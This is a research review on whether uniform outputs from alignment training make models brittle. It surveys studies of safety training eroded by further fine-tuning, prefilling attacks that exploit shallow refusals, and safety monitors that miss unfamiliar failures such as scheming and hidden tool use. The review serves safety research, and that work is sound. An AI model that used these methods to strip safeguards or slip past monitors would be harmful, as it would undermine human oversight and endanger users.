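The results show that pseudo-labelling, which caused collapse in summarisation, can greatly improve safety on another task. They don't show that collapse made the models safer, because Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity only in summarisation, so nobody knows how varied the safe answers were. The moderation tool also passes any answer it does not flag, including an evasive or irrelevant one.

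### When the rules change

Another way to test unfamiliar inputs is to change the rules of a task after training. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) does this with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, using a card game and a navigation task. In the game, the model has to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use directions such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test.

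The table shows success under the new rules before and after training. The game figures are the share of games won, and the navigation figures are accuracy per step.

| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
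| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

SFT made the model worse than before on every task, while reinforcement learning made it better. Its navigation score fell so far after SFT, from 80.8% to 1.3%, that it had probably learned to give compass directions whatever the prompt asked for. This is a clear case of brittleness, since SFT destroyed an ability the model already had. Chu and colleagues still needed some SFT before reinforcement learning to make the model's answers follow a stable format.

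Chu and colleagues compared training methods and did not measure output diversity. Results from other experiments are mixed on which method leaves a model more varied. In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation task, the SFT model was more varied, while in Olmo 3's Think line, SFT caused nearly all of the loss of diversity. The better generalisation of reinforcement learning therefore does not show whether variety helps or hurts. The *RL's Razor* experiments suggest another explanation, that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities because it keeps the model closer to its starting point.

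SFT's weakness may also depend on its data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training examples to improve SFT's generalisation, and notes that SFT on a stronger model's answers sometimes matches or beats reinforcement learning.

### Adapting to an unfamiliar point of view

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tests whether less varied models can still adopt a point of view that their training discouraged when a user asks them to. The experiment bears on a weak step in the case for brittleness, the claim that a model cannot recover a lost way of answering when a prompt calls for it.

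The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each offering two reasonable actions that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side, with separate training runs for each side of six values. The test questions were new to the models, and some concerned work or family, two subjects that the researchers had kept out of training.

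Each model took three tests. The default test gave no guidance. The steering test described one value and told the model to follow it. The model passed a question only if it could do this for both sides. The recognition test asked which action matched a described value, and the model again had to get both sides right.

Early in the first pass through the data, models trained with SFT chose the favoured side on nearly all the neutral questions. With further training, they became harder to steer. When steering failed, they chose the favoured side regardless of the instruction. DPO and RLHF had similar effects, and weakening the KL penalty made them stronger.

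On most questions where steering failed, the models also failed to recognise the requested view. This makes the loss more serious than a strong default, because the obvious way to override a default is to give a clear instruction.

Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama-3.1 models, whose steering and recognition scores were near zero, further on recognition questions alone. Both scores rose above 90% after a small number of updates, while the models largely kept their one-sided defaults. So a narrow default does not by itself stop a model from adapting. The quick recovery also suggests that the one-sided training had suppressed the ability to adapt without erasing it.

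There are reasons to be careful with this result. The recognition and steering prompts used similar wording, so the further training may have helped partly as practice at a closely related task. The models had trained only on multiple-choice questions. Some that could no longer pick the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words, although this ability declined with more training. Commercial developers train on many goals at once, which may do less damage than training a model towards one side of a single value.

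Dierking and colleagues also propose a training objective that keeps several points of view in a model's default answers. In preliminary tests, it moved the mix of views closer to a chosen target. They leave open whether a model trained this way can still be steered. The complementary test would be to restore variety with this objective and then check whether the model adapts better.

### Many attempts at the same problem

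All the results so far concern the quality of individual answers. For mathematics and code, where a program can check each answer, researchers often let a model try many times and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The share of problems solved within *k* attempts is called pass@*k*. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is

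$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems in a set of 100, and no chance on the other 20. A trained model has an 80% chance on 60 of the problems and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 4 on average and the trained model 48. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 80 and the trained model 60. The base model solves more on average once there are at least 28 attempts per problem.

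*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

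A model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems that it got right less than 5% of the time, and it gave at least one valid solution to 24 of them. The trained model solved 25 such problems, with valid reasoning for 23. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the base model's success on these problems.

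Pass@*k* rises with *p*, so its average over a benchmark can fall only if the model has become less likely to solve some of the problems. Single-attempt accuracy can still rise if gains on other problems outweigh this loss. Pass@*k* is also partly a measure of diversity, because solving a problem twice counts no more than solving it once. Less varied models are therefore almost certain to gain less from extra attempts, and the interesting questions are how large the loss is and whether it spreads to other problems.

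*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared all the answers a model gave during reinforcement learning with the same number of answers from the same model before this training. The trained model solved problems faster at first but had solved fewer by the end. It also gave fewer different answers to problems it had not yet solved, which showed that the loss of diversity spreads beyond the problems a model has solved.

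The second result, that training on solved problems made the answers to unsolved ones more alike, is surprising. GRPO, the method they used, learns from differences in reward between a model's answers to the same problem, so a problem provides no reward signal when every answer is wrong. If learning on each problem were independent, the answers to unsolved problems would stay as varied as they were at the start. The model loses alternatives on the problems where its usual answers fail, which is close to the claim that losing diversity makes models brittle.

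Song and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewarding rare final answers, with a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for an answer that has appeared *N* times. This bonus helped the model solve more training problems but did not reliably improve its results on new ones. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus if it has appeared fewer than four times and a penalty if it has appeared more than four times. This version and another that penalised repetition within a batch of answers improved nearly all the test results, including most of those for a single attempt. Some kinds of extra variety in training can therefore improve single answers too, at least on competition mathematics.

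### Collapse as overtraining

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that much of the loss of diversity comes from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts per problem in each pass. The share of problems it solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%.

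Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with a single attempt but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts. The training kept concentrating probability on particular solutions after single-attempt accuracy had almost stopped improving.

Chen and colleagues explain this with the formula for pass@*k*. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in eight, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is about 1.4 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, so more training on that problem cannot noticeably improve pass@256. But one success in eight attempts might be luck, and the model's true success rate could be much lower. If it were one in 1,000, pass@256 would be only 23%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Allowing for this, they estimate that about 97% of the potential gain lies in problems with no successes in eight attempts.

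They tested the explanation by changing which problems the model trained on. Training only on problems it never solved raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while training on problems it solved more often could lower pass@256. Their full method gives the most weight to the unsolved problems. The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 256 attempts |
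|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 83.8% | 88.2% | 96.2% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 77.5% | 84.6% | 86.6% | 93.0% |
| More weight on unsolved problems | 75.6% | 86.3% | 89.4% | 96.6% |

Ordinary GRPO had lost its lead by the eighth attempt. The weighted method kept most of the single-attempt gain and did better than the base model throughout. Stopping training after five passes also recovered part of the loss on harder benchmarks. The harm from narrowing under repeated attempts is therefore largely avoidable, though avoiding it makes first answers slightly worse.

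The two papers disagree about whether RLVR teaches new abilities. Yue and colleagues conclude that trained models only find solutions that the base model could already produce, though they think a model can learn new ones by imitating a stronger teacher. Chen and colleagues reply that a fall in pass@256 can hide real gains, and they found problems that the base model failed 256 times but the trained model solved. This doesn't prove that the ability was new, because a base model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each try would still fail all 256 tries 77% of the time. But both papers agree on the point that matters for diversity, which is that standard training can make a model less likely to solve problems that the base model could solve.

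### One attempt or many

These experiments do not show that less varied models give worse single answers on unfamiliar inputs. The less varied models often did better, though they had usually also learned from better judgements or more relevant data. No experiment changed diversity alone, so those advantages could have masked a modest harmful effect. A large effect looks unlikely, because GRPO and DPO differed threefold in diversity but only slightly in performance on news. The damage to steering and rule-following shows that training can make models rigid, but not that low diversity is the cause.

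Narrowing makes a model less likely to solve a problem over repeated attempts, sometimes by several percentage points on hard mathematics problems. Methods that avoid the narrowing can avoid most of this loss. These results support only part of the brittleness hypothesis, because most of the tests used harder problems rather than new kinds of input. The loss also matters only to people who can tell which attempt worked, as in the earlier example of two strategies. Anyone else would usually do better with the model whose first reply is more reliable.

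## Does uniform safety training hold up under unfamiliar requests and further training?

A model that gives the same refusal to every harmful request is about as uniform as safety training can make it. Its refusals might fail on requests unlike those it trained on, or after someone trains it further. Further training is common, because companies and researchers adapt openly published models to their own tasks. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, describe evidence that training a model even on harmless material, such as mathematics problems, can weaken its refusals. The most direct test of the brittleness hypothesis so far concerns further training, and the evidence about unfamiliar requests is less direct.

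### Four ways to answer the same harmful requests

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, taught two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, to respond safely to the harmful requests in a public collection called HEx-PHI. The requests were always the same, but the researchers used four different sets of answers:

- one fixed refusal, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that";
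- ten refusals with the same meaning and different wording, assigned at random;
- safe answers that another model, Qwen3-8B, wrote for each request;
- those same answers rewritten in ten styles, such as witty, poetic and technical.

Diversity here means variety in training answers, one of the four meanings set out at the start. After the safety training, Huang and colleagues trained the models again, either on unsafe answers to the same requests or on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. A safety classifier judged the models' replies throughout.

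Models trained on more varied answers reached a higher rate of safe replies in the first stage. In the second stage, models trained on narrower answers lost their safety faster under both kinds of further training. These models started the second stage less safe, but they still lost safety faster when the researchers compared models at the same level of safety.

This result favours the hypothesis. Every model received the same requests, so the range of requests cannot explain why some refusals lasted longer. The result also counts against the simplest defence of uniformity, because a single stock refusal was the least durable.

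The experiment supports only limited conclusions. Huang and colleagues tested the models on the same requests used in training, so the results do not show how the models would handle unfamiliar ones. They also did not measure how varied the trained models' own answers were. The four sets differ in more than variety, because an answer written for a particular request contains more information than a stock refusal and is probably longer. The cleanest comparisons are between one refusal and ten, and between the plain answers and the same answers in ten styles. Huang and colleagues plot the trend as curves but do not estimate how much each step contributes.

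### Why a single refusal might be easy to unlearn

Huang and colleagues derived a formula for how the share of safe replies changes during fine-tuning. In its simplest form, each possible answer is a single choice. Let *s* be the probability of a safe answer. Among safe answers, let $q_i^+$ be the share of answer *i*, and let $q_i^-$ be the corresponding share among unsafe answers. If $p_i$ is the share of answer *i* in the new training data and η is the size of the training step, then

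$$\Delta s\approx\eta\,s(1-s)\Big[\sum_i (q_i^+-q_i^-)\,p_i\;-\;s\sum_i (q_i^+)^2\;+\;(1-s)\sum_i (q_i^-)^2\Big].$$

Huang and colleagues call the first sum the driving force, because it depends on the new data. The other two terms make up the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current answers. The sum of squares measures how narrow the model's answers are. It is 1 if the model has one safe answer and 0.1 if it has ten equally likely ones.

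Narrowness matters because further training can remove a single refusal faster than a varied set of refusals. A training step lowers an answer's score in proportion to how much more often the model gives that answer than it appears in the new data. Suppose the model refuses 90% of the time and the new data contain no refusals. If the model always uses the same refusal, that refusal's score falls by 0.9 times the step size. If it divides the 90% equally among ten refusals, each one's score falls by only 0.09 times the step size, so the odds of getting any refusal fall much more slowly.

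The table gives the term in square brackets for this model, which is the change in the log-odds of a safe answer per unit of step size. It assumes that the model also has ten equally likely unsafe answers.

| New training data | One refusal | Ten equally likely refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | −0.99 | −0.18 |
| More of the same safe answers | +0.11 | +0.02 |

The model with a single refusal loses safety 5.5 times as fast, which agrees with the second stage of the experiment. But it also gains safety 5.5 times as fast, which does not fit the first stage, where the narrow models did worse. Huang and colleagues attribute the narrow models' lower safety to a stronger rebound force. In this simple case, though, the driving force grows even more than the rebound force, so their explanation must depend on something the simple case leaves out.

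The calculation ignores similarity between answers, assuming that lowering the score of one refusal does not affect the other nine. In a real network, similar answers rely on many of the same parameters, so training against one may weaken them all. If the ten refusals were so alike that their scores always fell together, they would be as easy to unlearn as one. Rewording a refusal may therefore give less protection than the calculation predicts, and answers with different content should give more than rewordings do. The full theory accounts for similarity with a table called a kernel, which covers both answers and requests.

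The full theory applies to supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and it assumes that the similarities stay roughly constant during training. The forces are too complex to measure in a real language model, so the experiments can only check whether models behave as the theory predicts. Huang and colleagues leave DPO and RLHF for later work.

### What further training leaves behind

A model can lose its safe behaviour without losing everything it learned from safety training. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues trained models on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until the rate of safe replies returned to its starting level, and then on the safe answers again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models recovered their safe behaviour in the last.

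The models' probabilities show why. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the starting model gave each token (a word or part of a word) of the original safe answers an average probability of about 25%. After the longest safety training and its reversal, the model replied safely about as often as the starting model, but the average probability was about 35%. Models can therefore behave alike and still differ in how quickly they will relearn. Likewise, a model that had learned harmful behaviour and then unlearned it relearned it after a few steps of harmful training.

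Huang and colleagues recommend more diverse safety data, but Springer and colleagues argue that better data curation cannot fix the fragility of safety training. In their account, safety depends on a small number of directions in the space of the model's parameters. They propose that training on an unrelated task can damage safety because the curvature of the new task's training objective gradually bends the model's path into these directions, even when the first steps avoid them. A random change would be expected to do little harm, because in a model with 8 billion parameters it would put only about one part in 80 million of its squared length into any fixed set of 100 directions.

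They prove that, under these conditions, movement into the sensitive directions early in training grows at least as fast as the square of training time. The loss of safety grows at least as fast as the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. Doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16.

The two accounts are compatible. The bound also depends on how sharply safety falls in the sensitive directions and on how strongly the new task bends the path. More varied safe answers might reduce either quantity without bringing it to zero, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of answers affects how quickly safety declines. Springer and colleagues do not vary any of the four kinds of diversity in their theorems, so the theorems cannot rule out such a reduction.

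### Harmful training can make answers less repeatable

Some further training causes broad harmful behaviour, known as emergent misalignment. Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that this training also damages a model's ability to portray different characters. They had models answer a moral values questionnaire as each of 100 characters, answering each question ten times on a scale from 0 to 5.

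Their measure of "robustness" concerns repeatability, and the inputs do not change at all. For each character and question, they took the standard deviation of the ten ratings. They then averaged these and took the inverse:

$$R=\frac{1}{\bar\sigma}.$$

If the average standard deviation is 0.1, robustness is 10, and if it doubles to 0.2, robustness halves to 5.

In two Qwen models, robustness fell by 38% to 47% after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. It fell by 26% after training on good medical advice, which is more than half the fall seen with harmful advice. The average spread of the ratings grew by roughly 61% to 89% with harmful advice and 35% with good advice. In the main experiment, across four model families, robustness fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code.

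Although Costa and Vicente call this a collapse, repeated answers to the same question became more varied. At the same time, the models used the rating scale more crudely. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings for 19% of its answers before training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. A single diversity score could have risen or fallen, depending on whether it measured variation between repeated answers or use of the scale.

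The experiment changed whether the training material was harmful. It measured variety in outputs but did not deliberately vary any of the four kinds of diversity. The harmful data probably caused both the misbehaviour and the unstable ratings, which fits the common-cause view. The result does not show that a loss of output diversity made the models unsafe.

### Safety in the first few words

Safety training can also fail because it changes too little of an answer. In 2024, Qi and colleagues showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the training's effect is often concentrated in the first few tokens. The model learns to begin with a refusal, but if its answer begins with compliance instead, it may continue much as it would have before the training.

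Huang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. Changing the model's behaviour at some point in an answer affects the overall safety rate in proportion to how often the model reaches that point. If a model already begins 99% of its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, improving what it does after a harmful opening can raise the rate of safe replies by at most one percentage point. But if an attacker supplies the harmful opening, the model reaches that point every time, and the safety of its reply depends on behaviour that training did little to improve.

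Safety training can be shallow without being narrow. Ten refusals with different wording could all take effect in the first few words and leave the rest of the answer unprotected. Training on longer, more specific safe answers might help, but it would not necessarily teach a model to recover once it has begun a harmful answer. Huang and colleagues did not test how deep each model's safety went, so their experiment does not separate the effects of shallowness from those of narrowness.

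The remedy is training that continues to discourage harmful text after the opening. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measured depth by comparing the probability of each token in a harmful answer before and after safety training:

$$\delta(t)=\log \pi_{before}(y_t|x,y_{<t})-\log \pi_{after}(y_t|x,y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t*, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A positive value means training made the harmful token less likely, even after the harmful text before it. After standard DPO training, the average between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3, so a typical token was about 27 times less likely than before training. With a method that introduced the training examples in order of difficulty, the average was 9.0, so a typical token was about 8,100 times less likely.

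An attack that supplied the start of a harmful answer to Qwen3-8B succeeded 60% of the time after standard DPO and 23.5% of the time after the ordered training. The other two models that Kumar and colleagues tested also improved, but by less.

### The same data in a different order

The main alternative explanation for unsafe answers to unfamiliar requests is that the training data covered such requests too thinly. In the domain-shift study described earlier, safe behaviour carried over between violence and cybercrime, but only when the training data taught it clearly. Kumar and colleagues examined coverage more closely by counting how often each category of harm appeared in their training data.

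They began with versions of three models from which other developers had removed the built-in refusals, then trained them on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. To judge how hard a pair was, they asked the model the same question before this training and compared its answer with both. A pair was easy if the model's answer was closer in meaning to the safe answer and hard if it was closer to the unsafe one. Training went through three stages from easy to hard, and they also added harder pairs gradually within each stage. After each stage, the current model became the new reference model for DPO.

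All the methods used the same pairs, so none of the four kinds of diversity varied between them. The table shows harmful-response rates on test requests, pooled over the three models. A category counted as thinly covered if it made up less than 5% of the training requests.

| Categories of harm | Share of training requests | Standard DPO | Ordered training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
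| Thinly covered | 14% | 29.7% | 7.5% | 75% |
| Well covered | 86% | 16.5% | 4.4% | 73% |

After standard training, the models were almost twice as likely to give a harmful answer in the thinly covered categories. The coverage explanation predicts this, although those categories may also be harder for other reasons. Ordered training made the models safer across categories and, as Kumar and colleagues emphasise, helped most where coverage was thinnest. That pattern holds in percentage points, but the relative reductions were nearly the same, so most of the relative disadvantage of thin coverage remained.

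So coverage appears to matter, but neither coverage nor variety in the training answers can account for the difference between the two training methods. One possible explanation is that replacing the reference model after each stage let the models move further from their starting point. This is probably only a partial explanation, because a version that kept the original reference model and introduced harder examples gradually still reduced harmful responses by 9.7 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the full method.

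These results weaken the brittleness hypothesis as a general explanation, because a developer can remove much of the unsafe behaviour on unfamiliar requests without adding variety to the training data. But Kumar and colleagues did not measure output diversity, which ordered training might have changed, so the results do not refute the hypothesis.

### Many failures, one response

A developer can also expose a model to a wider range of failures while still teaching it to refuse every time. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with latent adversarial training. Researchers using this method give a model a harmful request and alter the numbers it computes partway through the network until it complies. They then train it to refuse despite the alteration. Earlier versions of the method usually produced one kind of failure at a time, such as direct compliance.

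Chen and colleagues searched for many alterations at once and rewarded sets whose effects were strong and different from one another. They scored each set by the nuclear norm of a matrix whose columns are the effects, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Two effects of length 1 score 2 if they are perpendicular and 1.41 if they are identical. The resulting failures included role-play, answers in code and answers in other languages.

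The method made models harder to attack. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average harmfulness score over seven kinds of attack was 29.4 before the training, 10.2 after an earlier method that aimed at a fixed harmful answer, and 4.1 after training on varied failures. Training on varied failures also worked better than the earlier method for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though about two-thirds of its advantage came from a single attack that disguises requests as code. However, it raised the Qwen model's rate of refusing harmless requests that resembled harmful ones from 5.6% to 12.5%. The earlier method raised that rate to 21.5%.

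To test whether the variety of failures was responsible, Chen and colleagues trained the Qwen model on different sets of alterations. A set of 64 chosen to be dissimilar protected the model as well as the full set of 512, while a single alteration aimed at a fixed answer protected it much less. They conclude that the range of failures matters more than their number. The full 512 were unnecessary, but showing that dissimilarity was the reason would require a comparison with 64 similar alterations.

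The researchers changed the network's internal state and not the wording of the requests, but this is closest to varying the training inputs. The correct response was always a refusal. Uniform refusal can therefore hold up well against unfamiliar attacks when training covers enough ways of failing, as both the defence of uniformity and the common-cause view imply. This does not contradict Huang and colleagues, who varied the safe answers and tested further training. No one has yet trained models with both a wide range of failures and a wide range of safe answers to see how much each contributes.

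### More varied data does not always help

If limited training coverage explains most failures, training on more kinds of failure should help a system recognise new ones. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* using safety classifiers, which are separate models that estimate whether a conversation is unsafe. They kept seven kinds of failure out of the training data, including extreme flattery, scheming, insecure code and hidden use of software tools.

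Each classifier's threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. A classifier with 9 billion parameters then caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but only about 31% on average across the seven new kinds. The rate varied widely among these kinds, with the classifier catching 82.7% of replies that tried to control the user but none of the insecure code.

Feng and colleagues then added some of the missing failures to the training data. Some kinds of failure resemble each other, so a classifier might improve on one kind only because it had trained on a similar one. To separate this effect from a general benefit of variety, they compared two approaches for each kind of failure. In the first, they trained six classifiers, each with one of the other six kinds added, and counted a failure as caught if any of them flagged it. In the second, they trained one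 classifier on all six kinds.

Suppose the six separate classifiers catch 30% of scheming conversations between them, and the single classifier catches 60%. Both approaches used the same related examples, so the extra 30 points must come from learning the six kinds together. Feng and colleagues found that learning them together brought large gains for scheming and hidden tool use, but made little difference for most of the other kinds.

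The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single classifier, because the six separate classifiers may each wrongly flag a different 1% of safe conversations, or up to 6% in total. A single classifier that matched their detection rate with fewer false alarms would be an improvement. Even so, the results give little reason to expect that training a classifier on more kinds of failure will reliably prepare it for a new kind.

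This experiment varied training inputs. A safety classifier, like the image classifiers described earlier, has no output diversity to lose, so its failures on new kinds of conversation must have another cause. It is uncertain whether the same limits apply to a model's own refusals, because recognising a harmful reply and declining to write one are different tasks.

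## Do uniform answers make errors harder to catch?

The safety classifiers that Feng and colleagues tested missed most new kinds of failure, so an overseer may want a warning sign that doesn't depend on having seen the failure before. Inconsistent answers can be such a sign, because a model that answers the same question in several incompatible ways is probably guessing. A model that always gives the same answer doesn't show this sign when it is wrong. Similarly, a model that checks another model's answers will approve any mistakes the two share.

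### Disagreement as a sign of doubt

The best-known version of this warning is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues set out in a 2024 journal article. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes that article as the journal version of an earlier paper by Kuhn and colleagues. The overseer draws several answers to a question, groups them by meaning and calculates how evenly they spread over the groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. According to *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a program compares each new answer with one answer from each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

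If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group *k*, and there are *M* groups, the semantic entropy is

$$H_{sem}=-\sum_{k=1}^{M}p_k\log p_k.$$

*HalluScan* (2026) divides this by the logarithm of the number of samples, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a certain bridge opened.

| Ten answers | Groups | Semantic entropy | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 every time | 1 | 0 | 0 |
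| 1932 six times, 1935 three times, 1929 once | 3 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Ten different years | 10 | 2.30 | 1 |

Losing the spread of answers does harm only when the remaining answer is wrong. Suppose the model gave the mixed answers in the second row before alignment training and always answers 1932 afterwards. If the bridge opened in 1935, training has made the error more frequent and removed the variation that warned of it. If the bridge opened in 1932, training has removed four errors and a false alarm.

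Uniformity can also make an error easier to find. If the true year is 1935, an auditor who reads one answer and looks up the year will always catch the uniform model's mistake, but will catch the varied model's only 70% of the time. Uniform answers make errors harder to catch mainly when the overseer has no independent way to check them.

Even in a model with diverse outputs, disagreement between answers doesn't reveal every error. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) explains that semantic entropy targets only one kind of hallucination, confabulations, which are claims a model makes up. A model that has learned a popular misconception from its training text may repeat it consistently, with or without alignment training.

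### When all ten answers agree

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often an aligned model's answers don't vary enough for this method to work. For 40% of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, all ten sampled answers fell into a single group. Liu then compared base models with their trained versions on the first 200 questions. The table shows the share of questions with a single group of answers.

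| Base model and trained version | Base | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | not available | 28.5% |
| Mistral-7B, trained into Zephyr | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained into Tulu-3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The Qwen model's average fell from 9.3 groups per question to 3.6. Tulu-3, which went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, ended with about as many groups as its base model (9.3 against 9.5). Alignment training can therefore remove this warning almost entirely on some questions, but whether it does depends on the training recipe, as with Olmo 3.

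The size of the effect depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. Liu's main figures come from character overlap, which merges two answers if they share enough pairs of adjacent letters. This measures spelling more than meaning, so it could merge "It is legal" with "It is illegal". Liu calls it the most conservative measure, because grouping by embeddings raised the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group from 40% to 79%. But with two-way entailment, the method semantic entropy was designed around, that share was only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions, compared with 28.5% with character overlap.

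Liu replies that entailment is too strict for longer answers, which may agree on the main point but add different details. The objection is fair, but the main experiment limited answers to 40 tokens. On 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens cut the single-group rate from 32% to 8%. Two embedding models barely agreed on how many groups each question had (a correlation of 0.03). Liu takes this as independent confirmation because both found many single-group questions, but it also suggests that neither model reliably counts the groups for a particular question.

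The comparison between base and aligned models is more reliable than the 40% figure because Liu applied the same measure to both. It still needs replication, since Liu is an independent researcher and the preprint's only author, and the models tested had 3 to 14 billion parameters and were compressed to 4-bit precision.

### How much detection is lost

Liu scored warning signals by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5.

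Liu reports that semantic entropy scored exactly 0.500 on single-group questions. Any model would get this score, because these questions have zero entropy by definition, so right and wrong answers always tie. The number of single-group questions, however, could have come out differently.

Even where the answers formed several groups, semantic entropy scored only 0.572. TruthfulQA is a hard test for semantic entropy because it focuses on popular misconceptions. Liu's comparison of the base and aligned Qwen models shows that alignment training removed the variety in answers that detection relies on. It did not measure how well that variety flagged errors, so it does not show how many errors an overseer would have caught in the base model.

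An overseer may not need several answers, because token-level entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, can be computed from one. On the single-group questions, it scored 0.603, a weak signal but better than none. It may help there because ten samples can easily miss a rare alternative. If the model gives a different answer 3% of the time, ten samples will all agree 74% of the time, but the token probabilities from a single answer still reflect the 3%. Much of this information survived training in the Zephyr line, where average token entropy fell from 1.18 in the base model to 0.78 in the final one, 66% of its original value.

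On GSM8K's mathematics problems, token entropy did better, with an AUROC of 0.724. When the Qwen model answered only the half of the problems on which its entropy was lowest, its accuracy rose from 84.4% to 93.2%. Preferring its shorter answers worked better still, with an AUROC of 0.849 and an accuracy of 96.0%. Detecting likely errors therefore does not always require varied answers.

### Confidence that no longer tracks accuracy

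Token probabilities also become less reliable for spotting errors after alignment training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested base models and their aligned versions on 22,267 factual questions. The base models gave confident wrong answers to only 0.2% to 0.5% of the questions and assigned low probabilities to most of their errors. The aligned versions assigned a probability of at least 0.95 to many more errors.

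The study also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that gives its answers a probability of 0.9 but gets 70% of them right has a gap of 0.2. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the average gap grew from 0.018 to 0.262 after training.

This does not contradict Liu's finding that token entropy keeps some signal. If a model gives its right answers a probability of 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.96, it is badly overconfident, but ranking the answers by probability still separates right from wrong. Someone with enough checked examples can correct the confidence levels afterwards. Liu did this by fitting a curve that converts token entropy into a probability of error, which cut the calibration error from 0.182 to 0.021. The correction does not improve the ranking, so it cannot turn a weak signal into a strong one.

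Asking the model whether its answer is true worked worse. On TruthfulQA, the model judged 89.7% of its answers to be true, but only 41.9% were correct. The probability it gave to "True" had an AUROC of 0.427, which is below chance.

The spread of a model's answers can also misrepresent what it knows about uncertain events. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to produce answers in specified proportions and measured the error as total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target shares and the actual ones, so a model that should answer "heads" half the time but does so 90% of the time scores 0.4. In the OLMo-2 family, the average error rose with each stage of training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. Even the base models all failed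 the tasks with five options.

### Unsafe answers too rare to sample

Sampling can also miss rare harmful answers. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) finds that safety training typically makes unsafe answers rare without eliminating them. A handful of samples will then look uniformly safe even if the model still occasionally gives unsafe answers.

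The chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer follows from the same formula as pass@*k*. The table shows it for three rates.

| Rate of unsafe answers | 10 samples | 1,000 samples | Expected number in a million replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 100 |

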